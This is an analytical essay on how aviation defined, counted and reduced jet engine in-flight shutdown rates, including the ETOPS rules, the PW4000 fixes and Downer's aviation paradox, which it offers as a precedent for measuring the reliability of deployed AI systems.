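# Jet engine shutdown rates as a precedent for measuring the reliability of deployed AI

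## The fall in jet engine shutdowns and the question it raises for AI

An in-flight shutdown occurs when an aircraft engine stops in the air, whether it quits by itself or the crew switches it off. The aviation industry has records of these events going back to the first years of jet travel in the late 1950s. The shutdown rate, which is the number of shutdowns divided by the number of hours the engines ran, has fallen by a factor of roughly forty since the 1960s. People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have good reason to want a similar record of failure rates over time for the systems now in use. It would show whether those systems are becoming more dependable and how fast, but it is much less clear that anyone could produce one.

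### Why a shutdown is usually not an accident

The rules require airliners to be designed so that they can continue safely after the most critical engine fails at the most critical point of the flight, according to AIA/AECMA's *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response (PSM + ICR)* (1998), a joint report by the American and European aerospace industry associations. Crews sometimes shut down an engine as a precaution when they see low oil pressure or high oil temperature. Passengers often notice nothing as the crew stops the engine and lands at an airport with fire crews waiting by the runway.

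Airlines in India recorded 65 in-flight engine shutdowns in about five years, and the pilots landed on the remaining engine every time, according to Goemkarponn's *India reports 11 Mayday calls in 17 months*. The tally leaves out the Air India crash at Ahmedabad in June 2025. Older figures also show far more shutdowns than accidents. *Rotor Burst Protection Program* (Mangano and DeLucia, 1974) reported 2,854 engine shutdowns in the US commercial fleet in 1972. *Extended Range Twin Engine Operation*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, cites a NASA study of 513 jet accidents worldwide from 1966 to 1976, of which engine malfunctions accounted for 55.

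In 41 of those 55, fragments of the engine broke through its casing, which engineers call an uncontained failure, and damaged the aircraft. Two engines failing for unrelated reasons, which a passenger on a twin-engine jet might fear, caused two accidents in the first thirty years of jet transport, both involving four-engine aircraft.

Shutdowns are a useful statistic partly because most are mild. There are enough of them to count, and they can reveal a problem with an engine type before it causes a crash.

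### How far the rate fell

The fortyfold figure comes from *Engine Failure During Takeoff*, an article in SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety. The article gives a rate of about 40 shutdowns per 100,000 flight hours for the 1960s and less than 1 per 100,000 for the engines on current aircraft. Regulators quote the rate per 1,000 engine-hours, where an engine-hour is one engine running for one hour. If SKYbrary's "flight hours" are engine-hours, the rate fell from about 0.4 to under 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours.

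That condition matters because a four-engine jet accumulates four engine-hours for every hour it flies. If the 1960s figure were a rate per aircraft hour, each engine on such a jet would have shut down 10 times per 100,000 hours, and the curve would start a quarter as high.

SKYbrary's explanation of the old rate suggests that it is measured in engine-hours. It equates the rate with every engine failing once a year, which makes sense if each engine runs about 2,500 hours a year, but not if four engines share those hours. Loose wording is also common in aviation. AOPA gives the limit for long flights by twin-engine aircraft as two to five shutdowns per 100,000 "flight hours", although the underlying regulation uses engine-hours.

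But the SKYbrary article, last modified in February 2025, is a weak source because it attributes the older number only to "statistics from the 1960s" and doesn't name a dataset. That number needs to be checked against other figures.

AirlineRatings' *How is a jet engine tested?* (2017) supports a high starting rate. It puts early jet engines at 0.9 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, more than twice SKYbrary's 0.4. It gives no source either, but Flight Safety Foundation (1999), which reprinted the AIA/AECMA report under the same title, has a chart of shutdown rates from 1958 to 1997 whose vertical axis runs up to exactly 0.9. The two figures are compatible if 0.9 describes the first jets and 0.4 the decade that followed. The chart plots the rate against cumulative engine flight hours rather than calendar time.

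The other check fits less well with a fall in shutdowns, because the rate in its figures rose during the 1970s. Mangano and DeLucia worked at a US Navy engine test centre and used data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. They reported 2,854 shutdowns in 19.6 million engine-hours, or 0.15 per 1,000 hours. *Statistics on Aircraft Gas Turbine Engine Rotor Failures* (DeLucia, Salvino and Russo, 1987), a later report in the same series, gave 5,095 shutdowns in 20.7 million engine-hours for 1981, or 0.25 per 1,000.

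The increase in reported shutdowns may not mean that engines got worse. Both totals include turboprops, and neither report limits its count to shutdowns in the air; some of the rotor failures in the same data were found during inspection or taxiing. The FAA reports behind the two counts also had different names, Mechanical Reliability Reports in 1972 and Service Difficulty Reports in 1981, so reporting practice may have changed. Over the same nine years, uncontained rotor failures, the dangerous kind, fell from 30 to 16, or from 1.53 to 0.8 per million engine-hours. Shutdowns may simply have been reported more often, or crews may have become quicker to shut down a doubtful engine.

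The shutdown rate also depends heavily on whether it is measured per engine-hour or per aircraft-hour. American aircraft flew 6.4 million hours in 1972, so the same 2,854 shutdowns come to 45 per 100,000 aircraft-hours, close enough to SKYbrary's 40 to raise the possibility that its figure was also per aircraft-hour. If so, the true 1960s rate would be nearer 0.13 per 1,000 engine-hours, and the fall much less than fortyfold. The engine-hour reading still looks likelier, given the gloss about every engine failing once a year and the axis that reaches 0.9. But "forty" is rough and could be off by a factor of two or three.

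Modern figures can mislead for a different reason, because the lowest rates belong to individual engine models. AirlineRatings gives a rate of 0.001 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for the GE90, which powers the Boeing 777. That is 900 times lower than its figure for early jets, but the comparison is between a whole generation of engines and one of the best engines ever built.

CFM International's *That's Not Something You See Every Day* (2004) gives another best case, a rate of 0.002 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for the company's own CFM56-7B, which powers the Boeing 737. The company adds that a pilot will therefore experience a shutdown once every 165 years. It got this figure by dividing 500,000 hours per shutdown by the 3,000 hours that a 737 typically flies in a year. However, that calculation covers only one of the 737's two engines, so the aircraft will have a shutdown about every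 250,000 hours, or every 83 years. Any one pilot also flies far fewer than 3,000 hours a year.

Australian figures look worse than all of these, mainly because of how they are calculated. The country's accident investigator, the ATSB, counted 280 powerplant occurrences in over five and a half million flight hours between 2008 and 2012. That is about one every 20,000 hours, at least five times SKYbrary's modern rate, but "occurrences" include more than shutdowns. Flight Safety Foundation also reports the ATSB's warning that its rates by aircraft model use airframe hours rather than engine hours, which makes a four-engine Boeing 747 look worse than a twin with equally good engines.

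| Source and period | Figure as published | Per 1,000 engine-hours | What kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirlineRatings, early jets | 0.9 per 1,000 engine-hours | 0.9 | General figure, no source given |
| SKYbrary, 1960s | 40 per 100,000 flight hours | 0.4, if engine-hours | General figure, no dataset named |
| Mangano and DeLucia, 1972 | 2,854 in 19.6 million engine-hours | 0.15 | US fleet average, turboprops included |
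| DeLucia and colleagues, 1981 | 5,095 in 20.7 million engine-hours | 0.25 | US fleet average, turboprops included |
| SKYbrary, current aircraft | Under 1 per 100,000 flight hours | Under 0.01, if engine-hours | General figure |
| CFM International, 2004 | 0.002 | 0.002 | One engine model, from its maker |
| AirlineRatings, GE90 | 0.001 per 1,000 engine-hours | 0.001 | One engine model, best case |

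### When it fell

The best-known use of the shutdown rate is in ETOPS, a set of rules that let twin-engine airliners fly far from any airport if their engines are reliable enough. The dates of these rules make it doubtful that regulation caused the improvement, or at least the early part of it. According to FAA (2007), the final rule that put these arrangements into permanent regulations, American airlines could not normally take a twin more than 60 minutes from an airport. The FAA first extended the limit in 1977, to 75 minutes for the Caribbean, then allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988.

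The 1988 guidance set targets of about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for the 120-minute permission and 0.02 for the 180-minute one. A regulator would be unlikely to set targets that no engine could meet, so the better engines of the 1980s must have been at or near these levels. The drop from 0.4 to 0.05 is an eightfold reduction and makes up about nine-tenths of the total drop from 0.4 to 0.01. Getting from 0.05 to 0.01 takes a further fivefold reduction. In 2007 the FAA said the shutdown rate had fallen to less than half its 1980s level, a real gain but a modest one compared with what seems to have come before.

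The American count for 1981 doesn't fit this story well, and neither does the AIA/AECMA report, which dated the "huge improvement" in reliability to the twenty years before 1998. Much of the conflict probably comes from mixing new engines with old ones. More than half of the engine-hours in the 1981 count came from a single model, the Pratt & Whitney JT8D, which had entered service in 1964. A fleet average includes older designs for as long as airlines fly them, so it falls years after the newest engines have improved. Most of the fall probably did come before the 1985 rules for the engines on the long-range twins, but a large part of the fall for the whole fleet may have come later.

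While jet engines improved, the rate per departure of accidents in which pilots mishandled an engine malfunction stayed essentially constant for many years. The AIA/AECMA working group studied these accidents and similar serious incidents, in which a single engine's malfunction was harmless enough in itself but the pilots responded wrongly. In 27 of its 79 cases involving turbofan airliners between 1959 and 1996, the crew shut down or throttled back the healthy engine. The constant accident rate led the group to suspect that crews had become more likely to mishandle any given malfunction. Most pilots had once seen several engine failures in a career. By 1998, the group estimated that a turbofan pilot would see 0.7 to 0.9 malfunctions in a career, so many would never see one.

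### The same curve for AI

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, the amount of use over which they happened. For an AI system, the exposure might be conversations, tasks, or hours of work. That choice could change the rate as much as the choice between aircraft hours and engine-hours, which made a threefold difference to the 1972 shutdown rate.

Measuring a rare failure also takes a fleet, meaning all the machines of one design in service, whoever operates them. An airline with ten twin-engine jets, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 60,000 engine-hours annually. At the GE90's rate, it would see one shutdown in about 17 years, so it could never tell from its own experience whether its engines were twice as reliable as the average or half as reliable.

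The closest AI equivalent to an engine in service is a deployed AI system, meaning a model together with its instructions, tools and safeguards, as people use it. Testing the model by itself is not enough because the harm a fault does depends on what surrounds the faulty part, as it did when pilots shut down the wrong engine. Some deployed systems are agents, which carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. It is therefore not obvious whether a failure rate for agents should count steps or whole tasks.

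Providers also update these systems after release, where an update is any change to the model, instructions, tools or safeguards. Engines change in service too, but a mechanic has to fit new parts to each engine, while an AI update can reach every user within a day.

Could anyone plot a credible curve of deployed AI's failure rate over the years? The comparison with jet engines is only an analogy, and it might fail in several places. A crew that loses an engine will generally know about it, and somebody records it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer can go unnoticed by both the person who asked and the company that runs the system. Mangano and DeLucia could also add together the hours that American airlines flew in January and December 1972, because much the same engines flew them. An AI system that is updated several times in a year may change too much for its use in January and December to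 be combined in one total.

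## How in-flight shutdowns are defined and counted

Pilots, airlines and manufacturers can disagree about whether an engine has shut down. The FAA settled most of these disagreements in its 2007 rule, which defined a shutdown, kept engine-hours as the measure of exposure and explained how to calculate a rate from them. Some of these choices were conventions and could have been different. Anyone who wanted a similar rate for AI would have to make similar choices before counting anything.

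### What counts as a shutdown

A shutdown counts only if the aircraft is airborne, so an engine failure during the takeoff roll, before liftoff, does not count. The FAA chose this wording because people in the industry had disagreed about such failures.

The FAA decided that an in-flight shutdown counts however brief it is. For example, an engine may stop responding to the throttle when the airflow through its compressor breaks down, which engineers call a compressor stall. Pilots have sometimes restored the engine by cycling the start control, which shuts it down for a moment and starts it again. Some people had argued that this should not count if the engine then ran normally for the rest of the flight.

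Modern engines can recover from some interruptions without any action by the crew. If the flame goes out, the control system detects this and relights it. Continental Airlines complained that the proposed definition ignored this feature. Both Continental and United Airlines feared that events would count against them even though no pilot had shut an engine down. The FAA agreed and excluded automatic relights, because the engine was certified to relight itself.

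An interruption of a few seconds thus counts as a shutdown if a pilot cycled the control, but not if the engine relit itself. As airlines replace older engines with ones that relight automatically, the shutdown rate could fall even if flames went out just as often. Part of that fall would be a real gain in safety, since the aircraft regains thrust sooner, but it would not mean that the engines had fewer faults.

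The oddest exclusion is an engine that keeps running but produces no usable thrust for the rest of the flight. Some people wanted to count these cases, but the FAA refused because it had never done so, reasoning that the crew had not physically shut the engine down. Yet the main worry on a long flight over water is losing thrust from both engines, and an engine running without usable thrust is little more useful than a stopped one. An engine that recovers fully after a pilot cycles the control does count as a shutdown.

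The best defence of excluding losses of thrust is that it keeps the rate comparable with earlier years. The agency said that all its changes to the wording matched how it had interpreted its earlier guidance. If it had started counting losses of thrust in 2007, the rate would have jumped that year without any change in the engines.

Manufacturers must still record many of the events that the rate leaves out. *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to the FAA's design rules for large aircraft, applies to manufacturers that seek approval for a twin-engine aircraft based on its service record. They must list every in-flight shutdown, except planned ones during pilot training, across all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine. They must also list unplanned shutdowns on the ground, flameouts, and cases where an engine kept running but the crew could not control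 it or get the thrust they wanted. Each entry gives the serial numbers of the aircraft and engine, the phase of flight, the weather and the cause. Someone who thinks the official definition is too narrow could use such a list to calculate a broader rate.

Airlines had a reason to argue about definitions, since they could lose permission to fly long routes if their shutdown rate was too high. According to the FAA, many of the comments on its proposal were attempts either to reduce the number of events that counted or to soften the consequences of exceeding the limit. The definition applies only to ETOPS, so other shutdown counts need not follow it.

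### Why the rate uses engine-hours

Boeing argued that because the rate concerns shutdowns in flight, its denominator should be engine flight-hours rather than engine-hours, which include time spent running on the ground. The FAA replied that it had considered this in 1985, but airlines and manufacturers already had ways of tracking engine-hours, and it had not wanted to make them keep a second set of figures. By 2007 everyone understood the existing method, so the FAA kept it.

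The mismatch is small. Suppose an engine runs for 15 minutes on the ground for every flight. On a two-hour flight, the rate per engine-hour is about 11% lower than the rate per engine flight-hour. On a ten-hour flight, it is only about 2% lower. Short-haul fleets therefore look slightly better than they should compared with long-haul ones. For a single fleet whose flying pattern changes little, the error is nearly constant and hardly affects the trend.

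Counting shutdowns per flight instead of per hour makes a bigger difference. The engine maker General Electric pointed to separate FAA guidance under which a shutdown rate below 2 in 10,000 cycles (a cycle is roughly one flight) was not an unsafe condition. On ten-hour flights, that figure equals 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the limit for the 180-minute permission. On two-hour flights, it equals 0.1, five times the limit. An engine used on short flights can therefore meet the per-cycle guidance and still exceed the hourly limit. The FAA replied that the guidance was only advisory and could change.

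### The twelve-month rolling average

To get the official rate, the manufacturer or airline adds up the shutdowns in the latest 12 months and divides by the engine-hours in the same 12 months:

Rate per 1,000 engine-hours = 1,000 × shutdowns in the last 12 months ÷ engine-hours in the last 12 months

Each month, the newest month replaces the oldest in both totals. The FAA calls this a rolling average, though months with more flying carry more weight than they would in a simple average of twelve monthly rates. The 12-month window also includes each season once, so the rate cannot look worse merely because it covers more winter than summer.

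However, the rate reacts slowly to improvement. A shutdown in June stays in the calculation until the following June, even if mechanics fix the cause within a week. When it drops out, the rate falls, even if nothing about the engines changed that month.

The aircraft and engine manufacturers calculate this rate for the world fleet, including aircraft that never fly ETOPS routes, while each airline calculates it only for its own aircraft of that type. The proposed rule did not make clear which limits applied to which fleet. American Airlines and Continental asked why different parts of the rule gave different limits, and United suspected that some applied to single airlines and others to the world fleet. The FAA confirmed this. It had set the airline limits slightly higher, as a trigger for a thorough review of the airline's operations.

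### Why one shutdown can put a small airline over the limit

The FAA illustrated the problem of small fleets with two imaginary airlines. One has 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, and accumulates 730,000 engine-hours a year. Under a limit of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one per 100,000, it can have seven shutdowns in a year. The other flies ten of the same aircraft for the same hours each day and accumulates 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown gives it a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 hours. It then stays over the limit for a full year, even if it fixes the cause.

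An airline flying at this pace would need 14 aircraft to have even one shutdown without exceeding the limit, so a smaller airline's rate can only be zero or too high.

A strict limit would be unfair to the small airline. Suppose both airlines' engines have a true shutdown rate of 0.005 per 1,000 engine-hours, half the limit, and that shutdowns happen independently. The small airline should expect about 0.37 shutdowns a year and has a 31% chance of at least one, which would put it over the limit. The large airline should expect about 3.7 and would exceed the limit only if it had at least eight, which has a chance of about 3%. The small airline would therefore exceed the limit roughly nine times as often with identical engines.

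According to the FAA, manufacturers and airlines worried most that a regulator, in the United States or elsewhere, would revoke an airline's ETOPS approval merely because its shutdown rate was too high. They had worried about this since the agency first included shutdown rates in its ETOPS standard. The agency said it would not revoke an existing approval on the rate alone.

It also gave reasons other than chance for investigating the cause of a high rate. The manufacturer may not yet have told airlines how to prevent a particular fault, in which case the airline is hardly to blame. Or the manufacturer may have published a remedy that the airline hasn't applied, or the airline's own maintenance may be causing shutdowns without anyone there realising. These causes all produce the same high rate but call for different responses.

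The FAA therefore relies on investigation. The airline must find the cause of every shutdown and report its steps to prevent another. If more shutdowns follow and the agency doubts that those steps are working, it investigates further, taking into account that a small fleet may need up to a year to bring its rate down. If it finds that a series of shutdowns has a common cause or comes from a systemic problem in the airline's ETOPS programme, it will reduce how far from an airport the airline may fly or withdraw the airline's approval.

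The world-fleet limits in the FAA appendix are similarly flexible. They apply "unless otherwise approved by the FAA", partly because a new type of aircraft may also have too small a fleet for its shutdown rate to be informative.

### How far to trust the count

The count has two main strengths. A shutdown is a distinct event that the crew can hardly overlook, and the law requires the airline to investigate it. The industry was also logging engine-hours before anyone needed them for ETOPS, so the regulator did not have to create a new system or rely on estimates. Neither strength depends on exactly how a shutdown is defined, and the disputed cases probably matter much less than a failure to report ordinary shutdowns would.

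Even so, the shutdown rate partly reflects pilots' decisions. Flight Safety Foundation reports that in the Australian data many abnormal engine indications, such as odd instrument readings or unusual vibration, could be insignificant or even spurious. Yet 36 of them led the crew to turn back, and in 34 of those cases the crew shut the engine down. More cautious crews or less reliable instruments would produce a higher shutdown rate with the same engines.

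Reporting also varies across the industry. The FAA and Aerospace Industries Association's *3rd Technical Report On Propulsion System and Auxiliary Power Unit (APU) Related* (2017) covers engine-related hazards on Western-built airliners and other large civil aircraft from 2001 to 2012. Its data are most complete for major commercial operators. The committee's members may have received no event reports for many of the smaller aircraft models, and they had difficulty getting reports on aircraft no longer in production.

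Shutdowns were so numerous that the FAA and Aerospace Industries Association team did not collect all of them for the whole period. In some cases it extrapolated from a one-year sample to twelve years, which would hide any trend within the period. The team also warned that the participating organisations and the rules for classifying events had changed since its two earlier studies, which may have altered the reported rates. The study had a wider purpose than ETOPS monitoring. Its gaps are more reason to distrust figures for "all jets" than figures for one well-monitored type, and they do not show that manufacturers miscount shutdowns on large twin-engine jets.

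### Piston engines and the failures nobody counted

Small private aircraft mostly use piston engines, which work on the same principle as a car's. Shutdown counts for these engines are unreliable. ATSB's *Aircraft Reciprocating-Engine Failure* (2007) reports that British investigators looking into the 1999 crash of a twin-engine Cessna 404 near Glasgow asked several regulators how often different models of piston engine shut down in flight. The FAA and other agencies replied that they had no reliable data for such a comparison, largely because of "gross under-reporting".

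According to the ATSB, the FAA could give only a rough rate for piston engines of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 flight hours, a range so wide that it is almost useless for tracking progress. The limits for jets on long routes fall from 0.05 to 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a factor of five. The piston-engine rate could have improved or worsened by the same factor and stayed within the FAA's range.

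This is partly because the official accident statistics include an engine failure only if it damages the aircraft or injures someone, as Flying explains. If an engine quits and the pilot lands safely in a field, the failure isn't counted.

The flying hours are also uncertain. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the operator survey the FAA uses to estimate private flying hours still had methodological and conceptual weaknesses despite years of improvements. The FAA had discussed making owners report their hours, for instance at the annual inspection. For piston engines, then, both the failure count and the flying hours are doubtful, and better reporting of failures would fix only the failure count.

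Without a count of failures, analysts have used accident records instead. The ATSB cites a review of FAA records covering 34,406 accidents since 1973 to aircraft with horizontally opposed piston engines. The engine or one of its systems was a factor in 16% of them. For three high-performance engine models, the share was 27%, 34% and 36%. These figures cannot show that the first model is the most reliable, because its share would also be low if the aircraft that use it crashed unusually often for other reasons, such as bad weather or pilot error.

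## How shutdown reports led to better engines

Lowering the shutdown rate requires finding out why engines stopped and then changing something. Aviation has rules or guidance for most of the steps in this process, and these help explain how a failure at one airline can lead to new parts in engines at dozens of others. The share of the long decline in shutdowns that came from such repairs is harder to establish, because airlines were also buying better engines and retiring old ones.

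### From a stopped engine to a new part

If a compressor blade breaks in flight and the crew shuts the engine down, the airline has to investigate and report the failure. That airline may see such a failure only once, so the manufacturer, which collects reports from everyone who flies the engine, is more likely to notice a pattern.

The makers of an ETOPS aircraft and of its engines must in turn each report every month to the American regulator, the FAA, on the reliability of the world fleet. The rule, reprinted by ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair companies, requires the reports to cover every approved combination of aircraft and engine. A stricter rule applies to aircraft approved for ETOPS before they had a service record. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces regulations, the manufacturer must track each problem of certain listed kinds and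 propose a solution to the FAA. The solution may be a change in the design, in the manufacturing process, or in how people operate or maintain the aircraft.

To choose between these, engineers take the engine apart and look for the root cause. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodologies of Powerplant and Auxiliary Power Unit Installations*, draft guidance that would replace a 2003 version, describes the next step, which is to work out which other engines share the fault. If the blade came from a bad batch of metal, only engines with blades from that batch are at risk, and serial numbers can identify them. If the fault is in the design, every engine of that type may need new blades, as may other types with similar blades.

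The engineers then forecast how many more failures will happen before airlines can finish the repairs, and how bad those failures will be. They base the forecast of severity on past events. Between 2001 and 2012, the FAA and Aerospace Industries Association recorded 58 cases in which a blade broke and escaped from a high-bypass engine, the modern kind whose large fan pushes most of the air around the core. Two of the 58 had at least "serious" consequences, such as an uncontrolled fire, and one of those two was "severe", a level that covers deaths, serious injuries and forced landings.

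Suppose engineers expect 20 more such failures during the repair programme. At the historical proportions, about 0.7 of them would be serious or worse and 0.34 would be severe. The FAA guidance allows up to 1.0 and 0.1 respectively across the affected fleet, so this plan meets the first limit but exceeds the second more than threefold. Airlines would have to replace the blades faster, or inspect them in the meantime, to bring the forecast down to five failures. The severe proportion is based on a single event, so the 0.34 is only a rough estimate.

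Sometimes the FAA has to act before anyone knows the cause. The guidance gives the example of a thrust reverser, a device that slows the aircraft after landing, which deployed in flight and caused an accident. Investigators could not readily explain the deployment, but the reversers on other aircraft could be locked immediately. Regular checks could then make it safe to unlock them until a modified system was ready.

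Most remedies reach airlines as service bulletins, in which the manufacturer recommends an inspection, a repair or a new part. If the fault is unsafe, the FAA can require the remedy with an airworthiness directive. An ordinary shutdown usually doesn't count as unsafe if the shutdown rate is below the 2 per 10,000 flights that General Electric cited, unless the same cause could stop several engines at once.

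For ETOPS fleets, the FAA can also issue a directive to correct a group of faults that are individually safe but together push the shutdown rate too high. Without a directive, a manufacturer that wants a lower rate must persuade airlines to install the improvements. Airlines have reasons to agree, since a shutdown is expensive and a high rate can threaten their permission to fly long routes.

The last step is to check that the remedy worked. The FAA recommends tracking how many engines have received it, whether the failures have become less frequent, and whether it has caused new problems. The agency acknowledges that a failure rate may not be useful for rare events or small fleets. If engineers expected one more failure in ten years, five years without one would be weak evidence that the remedy worked.

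Airlines can also catch a failing engine before it stops. For ETOPS, the FAA expects extra maintenance that includes engine condition monitoring, which tracks readings such as temperature and vibration over many flights, and a separate programme for oil consumption. If an engine starts to use more oil, mechanics can remove it at a convenient time. Ordinary inspections help too. The FAA and Aerospace Industries Association counted 28 cases in twelve years in which heat burned a hole through an engine's casing. Mechanics found many of these during routine maintenance, because too little hot air had escaped to set off a warning.

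Monitoring can therefore lower the shutdown rate even if the engines wear out as fast as before. To know whether the engine itself has improved, a manufacturer also needs to count how often airlines remove it.

For the most dangerous failures, even a large manufacturer has too few cases of its own. Three competitors, General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce, all contributed to AIA's *High Bypass Ratio Turbine Engine Uncontained Rotor Events and Small Fragment Threat* (2010). It brought the failures of 1969 to 2006 into a single database, as the American accident investigators had recommended. The FAA's *Uncontained Disk Data Background* describes a newer dataset that runs to 2021 but covers only bursts of the heavy disks that hold the blades.

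### The PW4000 programme

In the mid-1990s Pratt & Whitney had trouble with the PW4000, an engine that powered Boeing 747s and 767s, Airbus A300s and A310s, and the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. Compressor and turbine blades were cracking, fan blades were fracturing, and a gearbox bearing was failing. Engine removals and shutdowns were both increasing. Norris reported in Flight International that the company began introducing fixes in 1995 and eventually issued about 100 service bulletins covering more than 1,600 engines. By 1997, more than 70 airlines had installed around 80% of the improvements. The 12-month shutdown rate fell from 0.014 in January 1997 to 0.008 in August.

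Norris prints a percent sign after both numbers, which can't be right if they are rates per engine-hour. A rate of 0.014% per engine-hour is 0.14 per 1,000, seven times the FAA's target for the 180-minute permission. At that rate, the 1,600 engines would have had about 670 shutdowns a year if each ran 3,000 hours a year. The FAA and Aerospace Industries Association counted 334 in 2012 for all Western-built turbofan airliners.

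The figures are most likely 0.014 and 0.008 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the usual unit for a 12-month rolling rate. If each engine ran 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would have gone from about 67 shutdowns a year to 38. The figures could conceivably be percentages of flights instead. On five-hour flights, 0.014% would equal 0.028 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, which is high but not absurd.

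The 43% fall probably understates how quickly reliability improved. The 12 months to January and the 12 months to August share five months, so the whole difference comes from replacing February to August 1996 with the same months of 1997. If the amount of flying was steady and the rate in the shared months was 0.014, the rate in the newest seven months must have averaged about 0.004. That would be a fall of roughly 70%, and luck would be a poor explanation for so many fewer shutdowns.

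The bulletins may not explain the whole drop in the shutdown rate. The claim comes from Pratt & Whitney, and the starting rate may have been unusually high because faults had been pushing it up. Only about half the fleet had the revised compressor blades, so a comparison between modified and unmodified engines would help, but Norris gives a single rate for all of them. Still, the company had identified specific broken parts and replaced them, and the rate fell soon afterwards, so the repairs probably made a real difference.

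Many of the remedies came from newer engines. Pratt & Whitney had developed larger versions of the PW4000 for the Airbus A330 and Boeing 777. It used the computer methods with which it had designed the 777 engine's compressor to redesign the blades that were cracking in the older engine's compressor. It was also testing a fan blade with a thicker front edge, based on the larger engines, to withstand debris better.

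Tests for ETOPS approval showed that some turbine vanes in the 777 engine needed improvement, but the engine entered service with them and Pratt & Whitney replaced them later. Boeing attributed 11 of the 15 engine removals in 1996 to these replacements, and 16 of the 34 in 1997 up to the time of the article.

### Repairs, new designs and retirements

The fleet-wide shutdown rate can fall because mechanics repair existing engines, because new designs are better, or because airlines retire old types. Separating these causes would require shutdown rates for each generation of engine over several decades. The FAA and Aerospace Industries Association report shutdowns only for 2012, sorted by severity.

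The snapshot's 334 shutdowns give a rough modern rate of about 0.003 per 1,000 engine-hours, based on the average of about 108 million turbofan engine-hours a year between 2001 and 2012. That is a third of the ceiling SKYbrary gives for current aircraft, but the estimate is too low if any reports are missing. None of the 334 shutdowns caused serious damage or injury.

For uncontained failures, the same team did compare engine generations. It placed engines from the late 1960s in the first generation of high-bypass designs and those from the 1980s in the second. The third and fourth include the GE90 and its successors. The team separately counted failures of low-bypass engines, an older type with a smaller fan.

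| Engines, 2001–2012 | Aircraft flights | Uncontained failures | Per 100 million flights | Per million engine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bypass | 22 million | 12 | 54 | 0.18 |
| High-bypass, first generation | 5.7 million | 34 | 601 | 1.03 |
| High-bypass, second generation | 290 million | 56 | 19 | 0.05 |
| High-bypass, third and fourth generations | 17 million | 3 | 17 | 0.03 |

The last column is calculated from the team's counts and engine-hours. It narrows the gap between the first two high-bypass generations from about thirtyfold to twentyfold, because many first-generation engines flew on three- or four-engine aircraft. The second generation and its successors don't differ reliably, since one or two more failures would have changed the newest engines' rate a great deal. However, aircraft with the newest engines lost power from more than one engine 106 times per 100 million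 flights, compared with 25 for the second generation.

The uncontained failure rate for all high-bypass engines fell from 349 per 100 million flights in 1982–1991 to 129 in 1992–2000 and 30 in 2001–2012. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much of this fall came from the shift to newer engines. First-generation engines made about 38% of high-bypass flights in the first period, 9% in the second and 2% in the third. If repairs had achieved nothing and each generation had always failed at the rate in the table, that shift alone would have lowered the overall rate from about 240 to 71 and then to 30.

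On that assumption, the changing fleet accounts for a factor of eight in the nearly twelvefold fall, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for repairs and everything else. The arrival of new engines also mattered more than the retirement of old ones. First-generation aircraft went from 1.4 million flights a year to under half a million, while second-generation aircraft went from 2.3 million to 24 million. If first-generation aircraft had kept making 1.4 million flights a year, the rate in the last period would have been about 49 instead of 30.

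But the first generation may not always have been so unreliable. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodology* (2021), in which manufacturers and regulators reviewed the most severe events in the same data, notes that the original airlines had sold these aircraft, which had often changed hands several times. The reviewers attributed the gap between generations to better design and manufacturing and to differences in how owners operated their aircraft. They found no severe events caused by poor maintenance at airlines under the main American airline rules.

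If first-generation engines had failed less often with their first owners, the second generation must have been much worse in the 1980s than it later became. Otherwise the combined rate could not have reached 349. Repairs would then explain much more of the fall. Differences in reporting between the three studies could also make the fall look larger or smaller than it was.

So the data support a large role for new designs, at least for these dangerous failures since 1982, but they can't show how much each cause contributed. They are weaker evidence about shutdowns, because condition monitoring can prevent those without any change to the engine. They also don't cover the 1960s and 1970s, when much of the fall in shutdowns probably happened.

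Even a perfect split would not show where an improvement originated. The FAA and Aerospace Industries Association define second-generation engines as those whose designers had incorporated lessons from the first generation. If a cracked disk in a 1970s engine led to a better disk in a 1980s one, the improvement would count toward the new design in the statistics, although the idea came from investigating the old failure.

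### Downer's explanation

In *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, Hayes and Skogstad (2025) summarise the usual explanation for why all this worked so well: aviation has strict certification, a strong habit of complying with rules, and redundant designs in which one part can fail without disaster. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that certification and redundancy cannot be the whole explanation.

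Downer, a sociologist who studies technological risk, starts from regulators' demand that a safety-critical system on an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours. Testing one system for that long would take 114,000 years, so engineers test smaller parts and combine the results. If each of two independent parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

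But the parts may not be independent. Birds fly in flocks, so if one bird hits an engine, another is more likely to hit the second engine. Laboratory tests can also miss something that matters in service. Downer argues that small errors of this kind are tolerable in most engineering but invalidate a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Yet airliners have generally proved as reliable as the calculations predicted, which Downer calls the aviation paradox.

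Downer resolves it by pointing to three features of the industry. Airliners fly so much that even very rare faults eventually appear, which gives engineers service experience. Engineers investigate those faults and refine the design, a habit he calls recursive practice. Airliner designs also change so little from one generation to the next that the lessons still apply, which he calls design stability. For example, manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners. In his view, regulators who approve a new airliner are really relying on the record of its predecessors.

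Downer's main example of an aircraft without design stability is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew passengers from 1976 to 2003. Its wings, alloys and cruising altitude were new to civil aviation. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, compared with 232 million for the Boeing 737 over the same period. One crashed near Paris in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners, and that its good reputation came from flying so little.

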